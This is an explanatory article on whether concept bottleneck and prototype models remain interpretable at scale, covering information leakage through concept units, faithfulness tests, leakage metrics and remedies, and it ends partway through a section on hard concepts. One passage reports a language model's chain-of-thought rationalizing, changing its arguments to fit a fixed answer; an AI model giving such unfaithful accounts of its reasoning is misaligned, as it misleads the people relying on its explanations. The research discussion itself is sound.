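# Do concept bottleneck and prototype models stay interpretable when they are scaled up?

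## What built-in interpretability promises, and what scaling up changes

An ordinary neural network that classifies photographs turns pixels into successive layers of numbers, and the last layer into an answer. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in between, and reading them tells a person very little. Concept bottleneck models and prototype models are networks with one layer that is meant to be readable. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the units of that layer stand for named concepts, such as "black wings". In a prototype model, they measure how closely the input resembles stored examples from the training data. The network computes its output from the readable layer, so in principle anyone who reads that layer knows what the output is based on.

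The best-known concept bottleneck and prototype models are image classifiers that researchers built between 2018 and 2020. By mid-2026, researchers had added a concept layer to a language model with 8 billion parameters and prototypes to one with 1.6 billion. It is unsettled whether these additions still make models of that size interpretable.

### One photograph, two networks

A model might have to identify a red-bellied woodpecker from a photograph, choosing among 200 species. The photograph could come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 bird pictures on which the inventors of both concept bottleneck and prototype models tested their designs.

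*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the task in two. In its bird classifier, a backbone, the ordinary unreadable part of the network, takes a picture and outputs 112 values, one for each yes-or-no attribute on a fixed list covering wing colour, beak shape and so on. A label predictor then computes the species from those values alone. It is a single linear layer, so each species gets a weighted sum of the values, and the model predicts the species with the highest sum. Building such a network takes little engineering. Koh and colleagues resized one layer of a standard network to have one unit per attribute, and added a training term that pulls each unit towards its human-supplied label.

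The two-step design also lets a person correct the model's concepts. If a shadow causes the backbone to misread the wings, a birdwatcher can overwrite the wing values and rerun the label predictor. Setting a concept to a chosen value and observing how the output changes is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues also tried this on knee x-rays, where the model uses ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, an intervention changes the model, not the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Giving the model the true value for swelling can still improve its grade, even if reducing the swelling would not help the knee.

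ProtoPNet, the prototype network introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), classifies the same photograph without a list of attributes. It learns ten prototypes for each species, each tied to a patch of a training picture, and compares patches of the new photograph with all of them. In the paper's example, the woodpecker's head matches a stored red-bellied woodpecker head with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a score of 4.392. The network then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. Its explanation is a set of picture pairs, each matching a part of the bird with a similar part of a bird in the training set.

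A CBM's units are named concepts, but people (or, in later work, machines) must label those concepts in advance. ProtoPNet needs only the species names, but its units have no names. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) also point out in *This looks like what?*, a survey of prototype models, that a match between two patches leaves open whether colour, shape or texture produced it.

### Rudin's argument

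Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. In this field, an "explanation" usually means a second model fitted afterwards to reproduce what the black box does. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a second model that always matched the black box could replace it. The explanation must therefore fail in some cases, and the user does not know which ones. If it agrees with the black box nine times out of ten, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect.

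Even an explanation model that matches every prediction of the original model can be wrong about how those predictions were made. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she worked with, so an explanation model that uses race could reproduce the predictions well but give a defendant a false account of how the prediction was made. She argues that models that are interpretable by design "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

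Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data whose columns are already meaningful. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest, is based on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model using age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the model to find and fix faults in the data.

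Pixels have no such inherent meaning, and Rudin claims less for images: that some forms of interpretability can be built into the network without loss of accuracy. Her example is ProtoPNet, which she co-authored. Chen and colleagues compared it with plain versions of six backbones on cropped bird photographs from CUB. ProtoPNet was more accurate on two backbones, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate on the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues did slightly better than a standard network on knee X-rays but worse on birds, where the best variant had an error rate of 19.9% and the standard network 17.5%. Rudin's phrase for prototype networks, "approximately as accurate", seems a fair description of these results, though the interpretable layer usually reduced accuracy on birds.

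Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that predict about equally well, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model, though she concedes that such models may be hard to find through optimization. And if equally accurate models differ widely on the inside, we can't tell from a trained model's accuracy whether it is readable.

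### Faithful explanations and rationalizations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote that a method's inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their precedent was attention mechanisms, which compute a weight for each word of the input. Language-processing researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until several groups questioned whether they reflect what drives the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted models presented as inherently interpretable to undergo the same checks as explanations produced after a prediction.

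Their paper rests on the distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which identify what actually determined the output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they thought plausible but unfaithful might be the worst combination. A judge, for instance, could mistake a neat account of a risk score for the real one. They also doubted that any method would be perfectly faithful, and called for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as yes or no.

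A post-hoc rationalization is an explanation that sounds right but names reasons that did not determine the output. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) recalls experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can also rationalize. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that answered "No" to both questions in a pair and changed its arguments between them to fit that answer. The paper considers whether the new wording merely led the model to recall different facts, but judges that the evidence on the whole favours rationalization.

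Building an explanation into the network does not guarantee that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The label predictor in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) could draw most of its information from somewhere other than the attributes. The model would still list attributes that any birdwatcher would endorse for each species, even though they had little to do with its answer.

### Four tests

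"Interpretable" is too loose a word to check, so it helps to break the promise into questions that experiments can answer.

1. Does all the relevant information pass through the readable part?
2. Does each unit mean what its label says?
3. Do interventions have the predicted effect?
4. Can people use the explanation?

Whether a model's output passes through its readable components depends largely on how the network is wired. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a language model design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them changes the output. Koh and colleagues describe a network that fails this test. It predicts attributes and species side by side from the same hidden features, so overwriting an attribute prediction leaves the species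 prediction unchanged, even if the attribute predictions are excellent. A strict CBM passes by construction. Many later designs do not, because they add a side channel, a path by which information reaches the output without going through the named concepts. These designs vary in how much of the output comes through the named concepts rather than the side channel.

A model can pass that test and still have inaccurate labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Everything passes through the unit and its contribution is calculated correctly, but the label is incomplete. The standard term for this extra information is leakage.

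With interventions it matters who makes the prediction and from what. Madsen and colleagues ask whether the explanation's own numbers foretell the result of a change. Write $\ell_y$ for the network's score for output $y$, $\Delta \ell_y$ for the change in it that an intervention really produces, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ for the change that the explanation implies before anyone runs the experiment. They require

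$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

for some small tolerance $\xi$. They add that the intervention must be of a kind the network met in training, since otherwise its response is mere extrapolation. If the score is a plain sum of concept contributions, the inequality holds exactly, with $\xi = 0$. It would hold just as exactly if someone shuffled all the labels, so on its own it is evidence about the network's algebra and not about what the units mean.

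The CBM literature mostly uses a more demanding version called intervenability, which tests whether the output improves when predicted concept values are replaced with the true ones. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls this an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) relies on it in much the same way. The test is harder to pass because the true values come from outside the network. If "black wings" has come to encode something else, replacing its predicted value with the true one is likely to make the output worse.

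The question about people is separate from the other three. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. So helping users does not show that an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation can also be hard to follow. Rudin cites the old finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and even the small bird CBM adds up 112 attribute values for each species.

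### Four things "scaled up" can mean

A claim that one of these models "scales" may refer to any of several changes, and evidence about one change is weak evidence about the others.

Scaling up can mean moving to harder data. CUB is a favourable case because of how its concepts are labelled. The attribute labels on individual photographs are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote over each species, so that if most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are. Every species then has one fixed set of attributes, and a network that reads them correctly has most of the information it needs to identify the species. The knee task is even more favourable, since radiologists use the same concepts when they grade an x-ray. Most tasks don't come with a list of concepts that covers what the label depends on. Formally, a list is complete when $I(Y; X \mid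 C) \approx 0$, meaning that once the concepts $C$ are known, the input $X$ holds almost no further information about the label $Y$. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real datasets normally violate this condition. When they do, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy however well it is trained.

An obvious remedy is a longer list of concepts. Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues trained, has more than 33,000 labelled concepts, compared with 112 in the bird CBM. Nobody can annotate a training corpus for 33,000 concepts by hand, so a machine labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The label test then applies to the machine annotator as well as to the network. The reader also has more concepts to consider, unless only a few matter to any one output.

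Scaling up can also mean using a larger backbone, which could have two opposing effects. A more capable backbone should recognise black wings more reliably, but it should also be better at packing extra information into the unit labelled "black wings". Which effect is stronger has to be measured, and a result from a small image network does not settle the question for a language model with hundreds of times as many parameters.

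The last change is in the output. A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it writes a token. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects ProtoPNet's design. Linking each of $K$ prototypes to each of $V$ possible outputs takes $K \times V$ weights. ProtoPNet, with 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, needs 400,000. With round figures of 10,000 prototypes and 50,000 vocabulary items, the count is 500 million, several times the size of the smallest language model they trained. They therefore use the prototypes to reconstruct the network's last hidden state, and the ordinary output layer converts that reconstruction into token scores.

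They also stopped tying each prototype to one exact training example, because a stretch of text has many reasonable continuations and the training data shows only one. And they kept a residual path for whatever the prototypes fail to capture, so that text quality does not depend entirely on the prototypes. Moving from classification to text generation therefore raised the question of how much information bypasses the prototypes, which did not arise in the original ProtoPNet because its architecture routed every classification through them. There is little earlier work on text to build on, since only two of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues deal with it, while 42 deal with images.

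### Optimization pressure

Training is a search for weights that lower a single number, the loss. For a CBM whose two halves train together, Koh and colleagues use

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g(x),\, c\big).$$

Here $g$ is the part of the network that turns an input $x$ into concept values, and $f$ is the label predictor. The first term is the penalty for a wrong species. The second is the sum of the penalties for wrong concept values, weighted by $\lambda$. Only the second term ties the concept values to their names. If some use of the "black wings" unit lowers the first term by more than it raises the second, training moves towards that use, whether or not a person could interpret it. Optimization pressure is this push towards anything that lowers the loss.

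The bird results of Koh and colleagues are consistent with this. Training the two halves separately, with the label predictor learning from true concept values, gave 24.0% errors. Joint training reduced that to 19.9%, and they note that the joint model may modify the concepts to improve at the task. Its concept values were no less accurate, with 3.1% wrong against 3.4% for separate training. Yet correcting concepts by hand helped the joint model less than the separately trained one. Koh and colleagues suspect that part of this came from the rough way they had to set the joint model's concept values, so pressure from the task may not fully explain it. Their knee experiment gives clearer evidence. When they set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so that concept errors hardly counted in training, giving the model the true concepts made its grades slightly worse.

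A label predictor can learn to use information beyond the concepts even when the concept predictor is trained only to predict concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a synthetic task with two input features and three concepts, of which exactly one holds for any input. A label predictor given the true concepts was right 74.5% of the time, which is about the best accuracy those concepts allow. The experimenters then trained one model only to predict the concepts from the features, and another to predict the label from the first model's outputs. Label accuracy rose to 95.9%, although the first model got the concepts right only 87.0% of the time. The first model's outputs were graded values rather than a plain yes or no, and they contained extra information about the input that the second model learned to use.

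A bigger network with more data and a longer training run has more opportunities of this kind, which is the main reason to worry that readability will decline with scale. But this worry is inferred from how training works, and Madsen and colleagues measured the opposite trend. As training compute increased a thousandfold, the share of the prediction that passed through concepts rather than the residual went up. One possible reason is that the concept penalty is also part of the loss, and a larger network gets better at lowering that penalty too.

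## How concept layers carry hidden information

Each unit in a concept layer outputs a number, usually a probability between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. If two photographs of black-winged birds produce 0.90 and 0.99, the user sees the same explanation, "black wings", for both, but the label predictor receives different inputs and can give different answers. Leakage often occurs through small differences like this one. How large these differences become, and whether the label predictor uses them, depends partly on how the two halves of the model learn.

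### Three training schemes

As before, $g$ is the part of the network that predicts concepts (the concept encoder) and $f$ is the label predictor. Write $\hat{c} = g(x)$ for the predicted concepts, $c$ for the true ones and $y$ for the true label. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** the encoder minimizes the concept loss $L_C(g(x), c)$. Separately, the label predictor minimizes $L_Y(f(c), y)$, so it learns from true concepts only.
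- **Sequential:** the encoder learns in the same way and is then frozen. The label predictor minimizes $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, so it learns from the encoder's outputs.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once by minimizing the weighted sum $L_Y + \lambda L_C$.

Under independent training, the label predictor is trained only on zeros and ones, so it cannot learn that 0.90 and 0.99 go with different labels. Under sequential training, it learns from the encoder's outputs instead. The encoder is trained without the labels, but its outputs may happen to differ in ways that help predict them, and the label predictor can learn to use those differences. Under joint training, the label loss also adjusts the encoder, so training can create such differences.

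### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains two equally common bird species, A and B, and every bird has black wings. The model has one concept, "black wings", whose true value is always 1. The mutual information between the concept $c$ and the species $y$, written $I(c; y)$, is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the species, which here is 0 bits. A model that used only the true concept would have to guess the species and would be right half the time.

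Suppose the encoder outputs 0.90 for every photograph of species A and 0.99 for every photograph of species B. Both values round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the unrounded value identifies the species, so a label predictor with a cut-off between 0.90 and 0.99 makes no mistakes. If the two species are equally common, the value carries 1 bit about the label, which is all the information the label contains.

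The concept loss barely registers this. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct value, its mean is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.99}{2} \approx \frac{0.105 + 0.010}{2} \approx 0.058 \text{ nats,}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Guessing between two equally likely species costs $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, and a label predictor that is always right and nearly certain costs almost nothing. The leak therefore adds 0.058 nats to the concept loss and saves up to 0.693 on the label. Under joint training it lowers the total whenever $\lambda$ is below about 12.

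A larger $\lambda$ would not solve the problem, because the two outputs can move closer together. Values of 0.98 and 0.99 carry the same bit with a concept loss of 0.015 nats, so encoding it still reduces the total loss for $\lambda$ up to about 46. The difference does become harder to read. Even with 0.90 and 0.99, a linear label predictor needs a weight of roughly 100 on that unit to bring the label loss down to 0.01 nats. If the concept layer passes on log-odds (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities), the same two values become 2.2 and 4.6, and a weight of about 4 is enough.

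Rounding removes the leak in this case. Both outputs become 1, and label accuracy returns to 50%, the accuracy the concept supports without leaked information.

### One concept that does the work of ten

The example is contrived, but a very similar experiment used real x-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) cut the knee model's concept layer from ten units to one and trained a separate model for each of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", which predicts the severity grade from the true value of that one concept. If the unit holds only its concept, the model should not beat the oracle.

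The jointly trained models beat the oracles on every concept, with root mean square errors between 0.44 and 0.50, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracles. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so a single unit, whichever concept it was named after, was nearly as useful as all ten. Margeloiu and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ as Koh and colleagues, which was 1 for this task.

They judged that the sequential models had roughly matched the oracles and had no incentive to learn about the label. But in their results, the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the other, which suggests a small leak there too.

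On birds, they also compared how much each concept mattered to the predicted species in different models. The sequential model's importance scores agreed only moderately with the oracle's ($R^2$ of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the joint model's agreed less ($R^2$ of 0.24). The joint model's concept weights would therefore be a poor guide to which attributes distinguish the species.

### Irrelevant, random and missing concepts

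*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* tested the sequential case further by making the concepts useless for the task. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but all fours and fives had been removed from the data. Both concepts were false for every image, so the model should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time, even though its encoder was trained without odd-or-even labels.

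The encoder's confidence that an image is not a four depends on what the digit looks like, because it varies with the image's distance from the boundary between fours and everything else. In this experiment, the output for "is a four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. Position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The label predictor had recovered some information about the image from the outputs for two concepts, even though neither concept was true of any image.

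Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced this to four clusters of points on a plane. A line separates the clusters where the concept is true from those where it is false. Each side has one cluster per label, so knowing whether the concept is true doesn't help predict the label. But the clusters lie at different distances from the line, and a soft concept value (the unrounded probability) reflects that distance. Label accuracy was 85.6% with soft values and 49.5% with hard ones (rounded to 0 or 1). When they repeated the digit test, accuracy was 67.3% with soft values and 50.5% with hard ones.

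*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* replaced "four" and "five" with meaningless concepts, to rule out their relation to odd and even as the cause of the leakage. Each new concept was a random flat cut through the space of pixel values, true on one side and false on the other. The task was again odd or even, with only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft values |
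|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that reads the pixels directly gets 99% accuracy. The advantage of soft over hard values grew from 3 points with one concept to 14 with a hundred. This matters for scaling because a longer list of concepts gives the network more places to put extra information, which makes high label accuracy weaker evidence that the concepts are relevant. With hard values, a hundred meaningless yes-or-no answers still gave 78% accuracy. The information here is in the true values, so this isn't leakage in the strict sense, but rounding cannot make an irrelevant list of concepts informative to a human.

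The same paper tested what happens when a relevant concept is missing. The label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts held, but a jointly trained model got units for only two of them. The true values of two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, yet the model exceeded 90% for every $\lambda$ up to 0.1. The two labelled units also carried information about the missing concept, and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75 (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing).

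Giving the model a spare, unlabelled unit did not reliably help, because the unit learned the missing concept in only some runs (AUC 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs). Even when all three concepts were labelled, the units predicted one another's concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although the concepts were independent in the data.

### Concepts read from the wrong part of the picture

Concept units can pick up more than label information. Margeloiu and colleagues examined the bird model's concept units using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. The map for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found a similar mismatch for a sparrow's bill length, and noted that concepts with similar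 predicted values often have similar maps.

Independent training didn't prevent this, so the label loss can't be the whole cause. The concept labels probably contribute too. CUB gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, so an encoder can predict leg colour very well by recognizing the species from its head, and the concept loss doesn't reward it for finding the leg.

Saliency maps are unreliable evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A more direct test is to change part of the image and check whether the model's prediction for a concept changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines it. For "has an apple", that would be the pixels showing the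 apple and not those showing the bowl. Under the paper's definition, a model respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect the concept's predicted value.

Their harshest test searches for the most damaging change outside the region. For $k$ concepts, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{x'} \, |g(x')_j - g(x)_j|,$$

where $x'$ must match the original input $x$ inside the region of concept $j$ but may differ anywhere else. A score of 0 means that nothing outside the region has any effect, and a score near 1 means that it can reverse the prediction. Such a search may produce images unlike anything the model will meet in use. A gentler test therefore compares only real examples that share the same true concept value and finds the largest disagreement between their predictions. The remaining test masks the region of an unrelated concept, and compares the effect with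 that of masking the concept's own region.

Raman and colleagues found that many commonly used concept-based models fail these tests, sometimes even when the data contains no misleading correlations. They trace the failures to encoders that don't clearly separate concepts.

They present locality and leakage as separate problems, and in principle they are, since a unit could read leg colour from the head and still carry nothing beyond leg colour. In practice, the tests for them overlap. In the worked example above, the test on real examples would give a score of 0.09, the difference between 0.90 and 0.99, which is also the amount of leakage.

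### Sufficient but not minimal

Is leakage just a matter of careless training? Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that it follows from the training objective itself. Let $Z_j$ be the value of the unit assigned to concept $C_j$. The concept loss pushes up $I(Z_j; C_j)$, which makes the unit *sufficient*: anyone who reads it can recover the concept. To make it *minimal* as well, training would also have to push down

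$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information that the unit holds about the input $X$ once the concept is known. Standard training has no term for this. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly. The layer is narrow in the number of its units, but a single real number can hold a great deal.

The title slightly overstates the case, because a concept layer that outputs probabilities could not carry extra information if its concept loss were exactly zero. Every output would then be exactly 1 for a present concept and exactly 0 for an absent one. But real training does not reach zero loss, and the worked example shows that very small deviations are enough to leak information. Even an ideally trained encoder would pass on some extra information when concepts are blurred or partly hidden. If a photograph leaves it unclear whether the wings are black,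 the encoder minimizes its expected loss by outputting the probability that they are, and that probability varies between photographs with the same true answer. Log-odds outputs are constrained even less, since 5 and 10 both mean a confident yes and both give almost no loss.

If the concept does not fully determine the unit's value, there is no single correct value to enter when someone intervenes to say "yes" for black wings. Koh and colleagues set the unit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". In the worked example the 95th percentile is 0.99, so a birdwatcher who confirms that a bird of species A has black wings would change the unit from 0.90 to 0.99, and the model would switch its answer to species B. Even though the model had every concept right before the intervention, confirming this one on every photograph would reduce accuracy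 from 100% to 50%.

Almudévar and colleagues propose adding the missing term to the loss. Their argument shows only that training without this term permits leakage, so the amount in any given model has to be measured.

### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy figures cannot reveal hidden information in the concept layer. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda$ = 0.1 and the other with $\lambda$ = 0.01 but otherwise identical. Both predicted concepts and labels with an accuracy of 1.000. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the second fell 67 percentage points short of that predictor's accuracy.

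To detect such differences directly, they define two scores. *Concept-task leakage* is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Dividing by $H(y)$, the total uncertainty about the label, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Subtracting $I(c_i; y)$ removes the information about the label that a good concept should carry, so the score measures only the excess. In the worked example, the score is the maximum of 1.

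*Interconcept leakage* applies the same idea to pairs of different concepts. Write $N(a, b)$ for the mutual information of two quantities divided by the geometric mean of their entropies, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The score is then

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\ N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\}.$$

If black wings and black tails actually occur together, the second term accounts for it. A positive score means that the predicted values are more closely related to each other than the true values are. A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

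*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead measure $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information the predicted concepts provide about the label when all the true concepts are already known. This conditional measure can disagree with the concept-task score. Suppose the "black wings" unit also encodes beak length, which is on the concept list and helps to identify the species. The unit's concept-task score rises, but the conditional measure need not change, because the true beak length was already known. Conversely, two units could reveal the label only in combination, which the conditional measure would detect but scores for single concepts would miss.

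### What raises leakage

Using their scores on three synthetic datasets, on CUB and on a set of skin-lesion photographs, Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes.

Weak concept supervision is the most obvious cause of leakage. Leakage fell as the concept supervision weight $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero. When $\lambda$ went beyond about 10, models started to learn the label badly, or leakage rose again.

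The form of the concept values also affects leakage. Models that passed on log-odds leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ helped them less, as the arithmetic in the worked example would suggest. Concept embedding models have even more room to carry hidden information because they give each concept a vector instead of one number.

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with incomplete concept sets in 14 of 15 comparisons. They removed concepts until a label predictor given the true values of the rest was right only 66% to 84% of the time, compared with practically 100% for the full list. In their hospital example, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. Training may store signs of spread in the "tumour grade" unit.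 A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly overwrite the information about spread.

The last cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. When the label depended on the concepts in a non-linear way and the label predictor was linear, leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the encoder adjusted its outputs to supply what the linear layer could not compute. Designers often choose a linear layer because people can read its weights, but on a non-linear task that choice can make the concepts less trustworthy.

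Makonnen and colleagues generally estimated more leakage with 50 concepts than with 200, and they suggest that a smaller bottleneck increases the potential for leakage. In the random-concept experiment, by contrast, the gap between soft and hard values widened as the list grew. Neither result establishes what happens in a large trained model. The random concepts had no meaning, and Makonnen and colleagues mostly generated their "predicted" concepts from a formula, not with a trained encoder that had to fit information into a limited space. A longer list could plausibly leave less information that needs to leak, while also providing more values that can carry it.

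### How far to trust the scores

As expected, the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues stay close to zero for independently trained models with rounded concepts. Across models, the concept-task leakage score also correlated with one harm of leakage, the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones. The coefficients were 0.54 to 0.84 on synthetic data, 0.72 on CUB and 0.49 on skin lesions. For interconcept leakage, the correlation was weaker on most datasets and not always statistically significant.

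Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is limited, because poor performance under intervention reliably indicates leakage in a CBM but good performance does not rule it out. A score that correlates with intervention performance may miss the same leakage that interventions miss. Estimates of mutual information also become biased as the number of dimensions grows, so the scores don't carry over directly to models that represent each concept as a vector. Finally, averages can hide leakage concentrated in a few units. If one unit out of 112 leaked the label completely and the others not at all, the average concept-task score would be below 0.01.

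The conditional measure has practical weaknesses of its own. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their losses. On synthetic data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimates moved in the right direction in nearly every configuration. However, their size and stability depended on the kind of classifier, and a few were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. The estimates may be good enough for comparing versions of the same model, but they are not good enough to show how much leakage a model has in absolute terms.

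### A benchmark with known answers

With real photographs, nobody knows the exact rule that links concepts to labels, or whether the concept list is complete. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Measuring What Matters* by generating the data. In one of their two tasks, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", according to a known rule about body parts. The rule depends partly on whether the feet are pointy or flat. Feet come in ten shapes, but the training pictures show only six, and one version of the concept list includes those six shapes but not the broader categories "pointy" and "flat". The list is therefore incomplete in a known way, and 40% of the test robots have feet that no concept describes.

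Skirzyński and colleagues trained four architectures on this list, once each, and computed both leakage scores. They tested a standard CBM, a concept embedding model, ProbCBM and ECBM. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM learns a single function that scores how well an image, its concepts and a label fit together.

| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
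|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM has by far the lowest leakage score of the four models, but a low score is a good sign only if a model's output demonstrably depends on its concepts. Unless someone intervenes, ECBM predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so its concept units do not need to carry label information. It is the worst of the four when judged by whether the readable part determines the output.

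Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether each model relies on leaked information by replacing every selected concept prediction with the same prediction rounded to yes or no. Rounding keeps each yes-or-no answer the same, so a model that uses only the concepts should be unaffected. On the robots where they intervened, the concept embedding model lost 18.0 percentage points of accuracy and ProbCBM lost 17.7. The standard CBM lost none, which implies that its label predictor was already using rounded values. Its leakage score of 0.0523 is therefore hard to interpret, since it may reflect graded probabilities that the label predictor never used, or concept errors that happened to correlate with the label.

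The results were different when a machine labelled the concepts. A CBM lost 11.3 points when its original numbers were replaced with its own rounded answers, and 14.7 when they were replaced with the true ones. Most of the loss therefore came from overwriting the original numbers rather than from the new values.

The same effect appeared with photographs of real birds. Skirzyński and colleagues took 25 species from CUB and trained one CBM on human annotations of each photograph and another on machine-generated concept scores. Before any intervention, the machine-labelled model was 84.8% accurate and the human-labelled model 39.6%. When every concept was set to its true value, the human-labelled model rose to 70.6% and the machine-labelled model fell to 44.5%. These figures come from a single run on a small part of the dataset, but a few wrong concepts would not explain a drop of 40 points.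 Most of the information the machine-labelled model used to identify the birds was in its concept scores but not in the concepts themselves.

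## Blocking leakage, and the case for keeping some of it

The most direct remedy for leakage is a *hard* CBM, which passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor. The usual *soft* CBM passes values such as 0.90 and 0.99, and the label predictor can exploit the difference between them. Hard CBMs and later remedies reduce leakage, but they also reduce accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, and some researchers now argue for keeping part of the leakage.

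### Yes-or-no concepts

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) train the encoder and label predictor of a hard CBM independently. For each photograph, their model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no answers at random from the predicted probabilities rather than rounding them, runs the label predictor on every set and averages the results. If the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.90, about 180 of the 200 sets will contain a yes for it. The probability still affects the predicted label, but only as a measure of uncertainty about whether the wings are black.

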